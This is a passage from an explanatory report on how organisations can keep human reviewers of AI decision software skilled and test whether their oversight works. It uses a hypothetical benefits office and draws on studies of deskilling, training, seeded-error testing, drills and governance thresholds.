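If unaided accuracy has fallen, the office has to find out why. It can compare results on the formal test, when people try their best, with results on ordinary days when it switches the AI off and audits the decisions later. Poor results only on the ordinary days suggest a lapse in effort or awareness, while poor results on both suggest a loss of skill. Testing the same people again after a few weeks without AI would show whether the loss is temporary, which neither colonoscopy study could establish.

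Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing experts' performance with AI separately from their performance without it. A combined figure can improve for years while unaided performance gets worse, because most of the work measured is done with AI.

Many organisations have already installed their software without recording a baseline, but they can recover part of one from old files. The benefits office could draw 600 decisions from the year before it installed the software, have a panel decide each claim again, and compare the error rate of the original decisions with that of recent decisions made on AI-free days. This comparison is less reliable than a planned one because the old claims may have been easier and some of the people who decided them will have left. Offices that have not yet adopted the software can also serve as a comparison group until they install it.

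## Arranging work so that expertise is kept and passed on

The benefits office recruits its reviewers from caseworkers who learned the job by deciding claims before the office installed its software. Suppose one of these reviewers retires each year from a team of ten, and each replacement learns the job by reviewing the software's recommendations. After five years, half the team will never have done the work they are checking. An office that relies on expert reviewers therefore has to plan how to train new ones, as well as who checks which claims.

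An expert needs far fewer cases to stay in practice than a newcomer needs to learn. The expert already knows that a large payment may cover arrears, and only has to use that knowledge often enough to keep it. A newcomer also needs someone to tell her when she is wrong. Before the software, a trainee who spent twelve minutes on each claim might have decided 25 a day, or 500 a month. At 50 unaided claims a month, which might be enough for an expert, a trainee would need ten months to get the same practice.

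Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "mis-skilling", in which people learn something false from faulty AI output. If software always counts arrears as one month's income, a new caseworker may come to think this is the rule. The paper also points out that experienced clinicians can lack expertise in a particular kind of case. A senior caseworker who moves from housing support to disability benefits may never learn the new rules properly if software applies them for her.

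### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

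The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that anyone who reviews AI-written code needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and they probably learned from it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average. That difference could be due to chance, though four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did.

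Scores varied widely with how people used the chatbot.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
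| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning, because the groups are very small and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The people in the last row took the longest and learned the least, so time spent with an AI system is a poor sign of learning.

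The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because their users don't even have to work out what to ask.

### Surgeons who no longer needed their trainees

People can also lose the chance to learn when a machine makes their help unnecessary. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane observed surgery for two years and interviewed people about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Trainees in traditional open surgery learned well by taking on more and more of each operation, but in robotic surgery the surgeon did not need their help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that these trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". When they did practice, surgeons kept interrupting to correct them or take back the controls.

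A few trainees became competent anyway, by specialising early, rehearsing away from the operating table and operating with too little supervision, but the rest struggled. KevinMD (2018) recounts that all of them were legally entitled to perform robotic surgery when they finished training. An office that judges its reviewers by job title or years of service could likewise treat unskilled reviewers as competent.

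This can happen without anyone wanting trainees out of the way. The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018) points out that letting trainees work with experts costs money, takes time and leads to errors, so technology that makes their help optional tends to exclude them. Beane reports in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership that intelligent machines often separate trainees from experts in other workplaces too.

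AI assistants may be weakening informal teaching as well. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues, and some reported less mentoring as a result. These are impressions from one unusual company, but the same could easily happen in a benefits office if new caseworkers ask the software about arrears instead of the colleague who understands them.

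### What clinical education has found

Many studies measure how well trainees perform while the AI is switched on. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a trial in which AI raised trainees' adenoma detection rate by 13 percentage points. The higher rate is good for patients, but it doesn't show that the trainees learned anything. When Pedersen and colleagues took similar software away from less experienced Norwegian doctors, no significant gain remained. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, but they looked back at the work of only six doctors.

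*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) tested learning more directly. In the study, 79 students had an hour's training in judging tooth decay on X-rays, with or without AI markings, and took a test without AI a day later. The AI group scored 27.7 out of 60 and the other group 27.4. Both groups had scored slightly higher before the training, so the study mainly shows that an hour was too little to teach this skill by either method.

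Results look better when a teacher is involved. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a trial with 45 first-year residents. The group that did best studied with ChatGPT and spent one hour a week with a doctor who evaluated and corrected its answers. That hour replaced an hour of private study, so extra study time doesn't explain the result. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a smaller trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52, against 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

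*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies that seem to disagree. In one, 372 medical students used AI for a year under the supervision of senior doctors, and heavier users later reported better AI literacy and critical thinking. In the other, 111 less advanced students answered diagnostic questions without supervision. Correct AI explanations did not improve their accuracy, and misleading ones reduced it. Supervision may explain the difference, but the first study relied on students' ratings of themselves, and the second measured performance with AI, not what students could do afterwards.

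### Keeping experts in practice

The most direct way to keep experts in practice is to schedule some work without AI. Cancer clinicians interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested requiring a certain amount of this, such as having radiologists outline structures by hand. Working without AI is slower, and some decisions may be worse. The requirement also needs enforcement. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though those in the second study had been warned. An office should therefore switch the software off for this work.

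Rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, may not be enough on its own to maintain their skills. The Polish endoscopists were in effect on such a rotation, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Telling people how they did on each unaided case might make rotation more useful, but the Polish study did not test that.

A simulator can present rare problems as often as the office likes without putting anyone at risk. Caseworkers can practise in the same way on closed claims with agreed answers. This mainly requires staff time and experts to agree on the answers. The dental study is a reason not to expect much from a single session.

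Unaided practice should include the thinking as well as the manual task. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration sensibly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low, but the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested were much weaker at navigating than at hand-flying. For a caseworker, practising the thinking means starting from the full file and working out which payments need explaining, rather than checking the arithmetic on a list the software has prepared.

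### Training newcomers

AI can be set up to ask questions or give hints before it gives an answer, or to withhold the answer altogether. The best evidence comes from schools. In the mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, another group of students used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints, and these students largely avoided the loss that unrestricted use caused in the later exam. The evidence from workplaces is weaker. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on decision support designed to improve both people's decisions and their learning, which found less consistent gains in learning than in decisions. These designs slow down the day's work, so a trainee with a daily target will want the ordinary version.

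Graded independence means giving trainees harder work and less supervision as they show they can handle it. Beane saw this approach succeed in open surgery. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes applying it to AI, perhaps by restricting trainees' access until they have basic competence. The ultrasonography trial suggests that a complete ban may go too far, since beginners in the trial did best with both AI and a teacher. A reasonable compromise is to let beginners use AI for explanations but not for decisions on live cases.

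In the benefits office, a new caseworker could start with closed claims, then decide ten live claims a day without AI while a senior colleague checks each one before the letter goes out. At twelve minutes a check, this would take 120 hours of the senior colleague's time over 60 working days. The new caseworker would start reviewing the software's recommendations only after passing a test without it.

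All of this depends on the office still hiring beginners. A protected junior post is one the office keeps for training even when software could do the work more cheaply. Nobody has shown how many such posts an organisation needs, but it can roughly estimate the number from how many reviewers leave each year and how long it takes to train a replacement.

### Asking people to explain their work

An institution can also test understanding directly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the conference doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. For the 2027 conference it also limits each author to five papers,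 publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and asks everyone to disclose how they used AI.

The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes and must show a listed author. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not present them. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

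The public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, whereas STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Watching one 25-minute video for each paper would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The organisers call the rules experiments, and authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos identify authors who don't understand their papers. An author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody asks questions during the recording.

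A colleague could ask those questions at work. Once a month, he could pick one of a caseworker's decisions, ask her to explain it from the file, and then ask what she would have decided if a fact had been different, such as the March payment covering one month instead of three. Someone who has only learned to repeat the software's summary will find that hard to answer.

| Measure | Main cost | State of the evidence |
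|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Slower cases, each needing a safeguard | Proposed |
| Rotation between assisted and unassisted work | The same, plus scheduling | Proposed; the Polish results are discouraging |
| Simulators and closed cases | Staff time and agreed answers | Tested for teaching, with mixed results |
| Manual flying | Training time and some extra workload | Official advice; may miss the skills that fade fastest |
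| AI that questions or withholds its answer | Slower work today | Tested on students; less clear at work |
| Graded independence | Senior colleagues' time | Observed in open surgery; only proposed for access to AI |
| Protected junior posts | Salaries and supervision | Proposed |
| Explaining one's work | Preparation and listening | On trial at STOC, with no results yet |

### A rota for ten reviewers

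Suppose a team of ten reviewers handles 10,000 claims a month and reserves 5% of them for practice without the software. That makes 500 practice claims, or 50 for each reviewer. A review takes six minutes with the software and twelve without it. Each reviewer therefore spends ten hours a month on practice claims, five more than the same claims would take with the software. Those hours could be scheduled as one session of two and a half hours a week.

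The office picks the claims at random before the software ranks them, so that the practice includes easy and difficult ones. It leaves out any claim where a delay could make someone lose their home. The reviewer sees the documents in the order they arrived, without a summary, and records a decision with reasons.

Claimants should not get worse decisions because of this practice. If reviewers working alone get 8% of claims wrong, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary process, the 500 practice claims would produce 40 errors instead of about 25 without a safeguard. So the software also decides each claim, but its answer stays hidden until the reviewer has recorded hers. If the two agree, the letter goes out. If they disagree, a second reviewer reads the full file before the office decides.

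This is independent judgement with arbitration on a smaller scale. At the rates used earlier, the reviewer and the software disagree on 55 of the 500 claims, and about 16 errors remain, fewer than the 25 expected from the ordinary process. The second reviewer must settle about 65% of the disagreements correctly, or these claimants will be worse off, so the office should check her accuracy before relying on it. The first reviewer sees the outcome of every disagreement, which gives her the feedback she needs to learn from the practice.

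Reviewers who practise on randomly chosen claims get little experience of rare problems. If one claim in 50 involves arrears, a reviewer will see one such claim a month on average, and in more than a third of months she will see none. The rota therefore adds five closed claims per person, chosen because they involve rare problems such as arrears.

| Part of the rota | Claims a month | Extra hours for the team |
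|---|---|---|
| Unaided decisions, at twelve minutes instead of six | 500 | 50 |
| Second readings of disagreements, at twelve minutes | 55 | 11 |
| Closed claims on rare problems, at twelve minutes | 50 | 10 |
| Total | | 71 |

The team spends 1,000 hours a month on ordinary review, so the rota adds about 7%. At €30 an hour it costs €2,130 a month, or 21 cents for each of the 10,000 claims. Nobody has shown that 50 claims a month is enough to maintain a caseworker's skill, so the office should treat 5% as a starting point and change it if unaided test results fall. Managers should have to report any cancelled practice hours along with the backlog.

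### Who should pay for training

The rota maintains skills that the office uses, so the office should pay for it. Training newcomers is harder to fund. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers have little reason to pay for general skills, because workers can take them to a competitor. Trainees can pay for the training by accepting lower wages, but many can't afford to.

AI makes this problem worse by reducing how much useful work a beginner does while learning. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. That can make sense for one company, but those people gained their intuition in junior jobs that other employers paid for. If every employer hired this way, there would eventually be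 no experienced people left to hire.

Suppose ten benefits offices each need two new caseworkers a year, and training one costs €15,000. If four offices train all 20, each spends €75,000 and the other six spend nothing. The four then have a reason to stop training and recruit from each other. A shared fund would remove that reason. Each office would pay in €30,000 a year, and the fund would pay €15,000 for every trainee who passes a test taken without AI. Paying for test results rather than attendance would avoid rewarding offices for trainees who complete the training but can't do the work.

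Employers sometimes make trainees repay the cost of their training if they leave early. This protects the employer, but it puts the risk on trainees, who are least able to bear it, and can trap them in bad jobs. A shared fund is fairer if each organisation contributes according to how many decisions it relies on human reviewers to check. An employer that hires only experienced reviewers would then still pay its share of training new ones.

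## Testing whether oversight works once it is running

Well-trained reviewers with a good screen and regular practice may still miss most of the software's errors, so the benefits office has to keep testing the review while it runs. The override rate is the easiest figure to report because the software already records it, but it is a poor measure of accuracy.

Reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. The caseworkers who review every claim change 3.9% of recommendations and leave 490 errors a month. Someone who changed 3.9% at random would correct about 20 of the software's 500 errors and spoil about 371 correct recommendations, leaving about 851 errors. A perfect judge who changed 3.9% would leave 110.

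The rate is also hard to interpret when it changes. It may fall because the supplier has improved the software or because caseworkers have stopped opening the files. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how likely domestic violence is. According to an external audit that the EDPS cites, officers went along with its advice 95% of the time. That would be too often if the system were right 80% of the time, and too rarely if it were right 99% of the time.

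An overall rate can also combine decisions that get careful review with decisions that get none. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the scores, profiles and answers of successful candidates but rejects low scorers with a click. The benefits office should therefore test refusals and grants separately. It should still log each override and the reason for it, as the ICO's *Human review* recommends, because the log shows which decisions to examine.

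The table lists five more informative tests. Its estimates of staff time are for the benefits office and assume nine minutes to read a file, twelve to review a claim and thirty to prepare a seeded error.

| Test | What it measures | Cost | How people can game or misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Catch rate, and false override rate if the office adds claims with correct recommendations | About 90 hours for 100 claims of each kind | Staff learn to recognise the seeds; managers choose easy ones or rank people on a handful |
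| Blind re-review | Errors left in real decisions | 30 hours for 200 claims, plus a panel for disagreements | Managers pick tidy files |
| Outcomes on appeal | Wrongful refusals that claimants noticed and fought | Little, since the office hears appeals anyway | The office makes appealing harder, or concedes strong cases and leaves them out of the count |
| Review time against difficulty | Whether people spend longer on harder files | Almost nothing if the screen keeps logs | Staff leave files open; managers use the logs to watch individuals |
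| Takeover drills | Whether staff notice a failure and can work without the software | A day of slower work | Managers announce the date and bring in their best people |

### False threats in airport X-rays

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the method's principles to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was adding the method to its new airport baggage scanners, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

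The airport version is called threat image projection. The scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. Real bombs are rare, so the projected ones also give screeners something to find, which should make them less likely to miss a real one.

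*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The aim was to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones, given that some people happen to get easier images. The measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required between 93 and 189 images per screener in six months. When a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, psychologists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.8 required 214 images on average and reaching 0.9 required 481, but the average screener saw only 345.

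The scores did predict how well screeners detected real objects. The airport ran covert tests in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

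One likely reason is that some projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images, and 24% contained visible artefacts. Screeners may also learn to recognise the images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the data can't show how much of the rise was due to skill rather than familiarity. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

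Projection scores can also reveal bad working conditions. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection dropped after ten minutes when workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A manager who sees this pattern should shorten shifts before retraining anyone.

### Seeding benefits claims

The benefits office can seed errors in closed claims for which a panel has already agreed the right answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and introducing one known change. For a benefits claim, someone would alter one thing in the summary or recommendation, change the claimant's name and put the claim in the ordinary queue. The system would block the letter and tell the caseworker about the seeded error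 as soon as she had decided. Staff should know that the office seeds errors, but not which claims contain them.

The seeded errors have to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but an omission was also decisive in the arrears case. An office that seeds only wrong figures would never learn whether its caseworkers notice a missing letter.

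Seeds placed in the queue test only the caseworker. To test everything that comes before her, the office can run a covert test, as airports do, by submitting a complete invented claim with the employer's letter on page 31. It can then see whether the software reads the letter, whether the summary mentions it and whether the claim reaches a person.

Seeding may also make caseworkers more alert to real errors if it makes errors noticeably more common. This helps while the seeding continues, but the measured catch rate may not hold once it stops.

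### How many seeds are enough

If caseworkers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate probably lies between about 30% and 50% (a 95% confidence interval). That is too wide to show whether a new screen has raised the rate from 30% to 40%. The number of seeds needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. Telling 40% from 30% takes 356 seeds in each group. Telling 40% from 20% takes 82, and telling 40% from 35% takes about 1,470.

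Suppose ten reviewers each handle 1,000 claims a month, and the office adds ten seeds to each queue. The team would reach 356 seeds in under four months, but a single reviewer would need three years. The office can therefore compare two versions of the screen fairly soon, but it should not discipline anyone over a few missed seeds. The comparison may need more than 356 seeds if reviewers differ widely, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

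The office must also test caseworkers on correct recommendations, since a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. If caseworkers wrongly change 8 of 400 correct recommendations, their false override rate could be from 1% to 4%. With a catch rate of 40%, review then breaks even at a software error rate between 2.4% and 9%. The software's actual error rate of 5% falls within that range, so the office still can't tell whether review helps.

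Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates into the sensitivity index used in signal detection theory:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who overrides at random scores 0. Caseworkers who catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations score 1.80. The more suspicious caseworkers in the earlier example, with rates of 60% and 5%, score 1.90, so they have mainly become more willing to override. The difference of 0.10 could be due to chance, because in Gan and Gan's example a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25.

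### Checking real decisions

Seeding errors tests only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. In a blind re-review, a second person checks a sample of real claims without seeing the software's answer or the first caseworker's. If 10 of 200 decisions are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 9%.

The second person makes mistakes too. If she gets 8% of claims wrong when working alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the original ones, she will disagree with about 24 of the 200 decisions, but only about nine of those decisions will actually be wrong. A panel therefore has to settle the disagreements before the office counts them as errors.

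Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which re-reviewing them tests directly. Reading all 390 overrides from one month would take nearly 60 hours. If 200 of them were right, the share would be 51%, give or take about five points, so one month would not show whether review helps. If the share still can't be distinguished from 50% after several months, any gain in accuracy is probably too small to justify the cost.

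Appeals bring in evidence that the file may lack, but they are a poor way to estimate an error rate. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 60 claimants appeal and 30 win. At least 3% of the refusals were wrong, but that doesn't mean half of the other 940 were. Wrongful grants don't appear in the figures because claimants have no reason to appeal them.

Review times are useful mainly as a warning. A caseworker who spends a minute on a forty-page file can't have read it, but one who spends twelve minutes may still accept a wrong recommendation. The office should report times for the team, delete individual logs after a few months and agree with staff what managers may use them for. When times are too short, it should check the workload first. The EDPS similarly advises asking why a system allowed an error before blaming the person who missed it.

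### Drills for taking over

The office has to switch the software off to find out whether staff can manage without it. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day at twelve minutes a claim could decide 350 claims a day. About 500 arrive, so the backlog would grow by about 150 a day. A drill would show whether that estimate is right, and mixing closed claims into the day's work would show how accurate the reviewers' decisions are.

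Good results while the software is running don't predict how well people will do in a drill without it. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that chose how much human practice to pay for. With the most informative automated checker, an organisation caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but it had stopped routine practice and caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With the least informative checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that a more informative checker leads organisations to cut practice, so their staff miss more errors when it fails.

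Retraining people after a failure may come too late. If a team loses 10% of its remaining ability each month and retraining takes four months to arrive, the team has to start about 52% above the minimum it needs (1 ÷ 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52). An office that tested its staff's unaided skill before installing the software can repeat the test every year to see how fast that skill is falling.

Nuclear regulation offers a model for keeping skills current. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. Anyone who works too few shifts has to complete 40 supervised hours before returning. A benefits office could require staff to decide a minimum number of claims without AI, pass an annual test, and work under supervision before returning if they fall short of the minimum, though it would have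 to find out how many claims are enough.

Another drill should keep the software running but have it give wrong answers. The supplier could reproduce a faulty update on a training copy while the office times how long staff take to report it. Most participants in the heart-sound study didn't notice the system failing, so the office should also score the software's own answers on new claims every month.

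### Measuring effects as people get used to the AI

A single test also misses the changes that come as people get used to an AI system. Wang and Baiocchi write the effect of AI assistance as a sum:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference in results between people using the AI for the first time and people who have never had it, measured on the same date. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had it all along and those first-time users. Suppose caseworkers who have never had the software get 8% of claims wrong, first-time users get 4% wrong, and those who have used it for six months get 5.5% wrong. After six months, the software still prevents 2.5 errors per 100 claims, but a one-week pilot would have suggested that it prevents four.

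Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out why a benefit has shrunk. Seeding both wrong and correct recommendations would also help, because growing over-reliance lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, while growing distrust tends to raise them.

Many trials switch the AI on or off at random for each decision. This is convenient, but everyone in such a trial gets only partial exposure. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, a long trial of this kind understates the AI's effect on accuracy by:

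(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

Here p is the share of decisions made with AI, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is how much more often people agree with it once they are fully used to it. If p is 50%, a is 95% and b is 10 percentage points, the trial understates the effect by 4.5 points. It also understates the harm to the catch rate, because people who agree more often with a mostly accurate system make fewer errors overall but miss more of its mistakes.

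Wang and Baiocchi's design with staggered starting and stopping dates avoids this bias, because it randomises people instead of decisions, but it needs many participants. In one set of their simulations, with b at ten points, it needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. An office with twenty caseworkers would do better to make the simpler comparison between ten who have the AI and ten still waiting for it, and to pool its results with those of other offices. If the two groups would influence each other, whole offices should be randomised instead.

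Where everyone already uses the software, the office can still keep seeding errors and plot the share each reviewer catches against their months of use. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that overseeing makes people worse at it, that share should fall. The office should also plot it against time into the shift, because people in the planted-command study blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

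### Testing whether anyone can answer for a decision

Accuracy tests can't show whether the person named on a refusal can answer for it, so the office also needs the earlier test, in which signers explain fifty refusals chosen at random. If they can explain all fifty, the office can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 6% of all refusals lack an explanation. If they fail to explain five of the fifty, the share of all refusals that lack an explanation is probably between 4% and 21%.

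Testing whether the signers had the power to decide otherwise is harder, because a signer who never disagrees never finds out. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests asking how reviewers can go against the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, correct or add to its data. The office should check the answers by following fifty overrides through to the final letter and recording how many took effect, how many a manager reversed and how long each one took. Someone from outside the team should also ask caseworkers whether anyone has discouraged them from overriding. In the Polish job centres, the log would not have revealed such discouragement.

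The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether she keeps to a sound decision under pressure. An office running this test should use only invented claims and tell her afterwards, or she may learn not to trust her own files.

### Rules for changing or ending the arrangement

The benefits office should decide how it will respond to bad results before it has any, because managers who have already paid for the software will be tempted to explain them away. The ICO recommends setting the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in the test plan. The thresholds below are examples.

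| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The catch rate is significantly below its level at launch, with at least 356 seeds in each period, or more than five of fifty signers can't explain a refusal | Redesign the review |
| Review still costs more than it saves after two redesigns, at the prices the office set beforehand | Remove the reviewer from routine claims and keep random checks, appeals and unaided practice |
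| At least 20 of the software's recommendations in a monthly sample of 200 are wrong | Suspend the software and investigate |
| Decisions made with the software and the best affordable review do more harm than those of unaided staff | Withdraw the software |

A limit of 20 errors in a monthly sample of 200 causes few false alarms but still catches a large rise in the error rate. If the software's error rate is the usual 5%, a sample will reach the limit less than once in 200 months. If a faulty update raises the rate to 15%, a sample will reach it about 98% of the time. A lower limit would cause more false alarms, which is a problem when an office tests often. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

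Before removing the reviewer, the office should check that its refusals would still be lawful and that someone else could explain them.

Any caseworker or supervisor should be able to pause the software when something looks wrong, without having to prove it first. A named senior official should have the power to redesign the review, remove the reviewer, or withdraw or restart the software. That official should not answer for the office's processing targets and should receive the test results directly. The supplier should provide evidence but have no say in these decisions. Reviewers shouldn't be responsible for them either. The Dutch regulator's draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, says that responsibility "should not lie with the assessor alone".

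That official may also be reluctant to admit failure, as senior officials were with Robodebt. An external auditor should therefore receive the same results, and the office should publish them along with any change to the thresholds and the reason for it. A changed threshold should apply only to later tests. The official needs a fallback plan that staff have rehearsed and that sets out which claims to decide first, because suspending the software would add 150 claims a day to the backlog.
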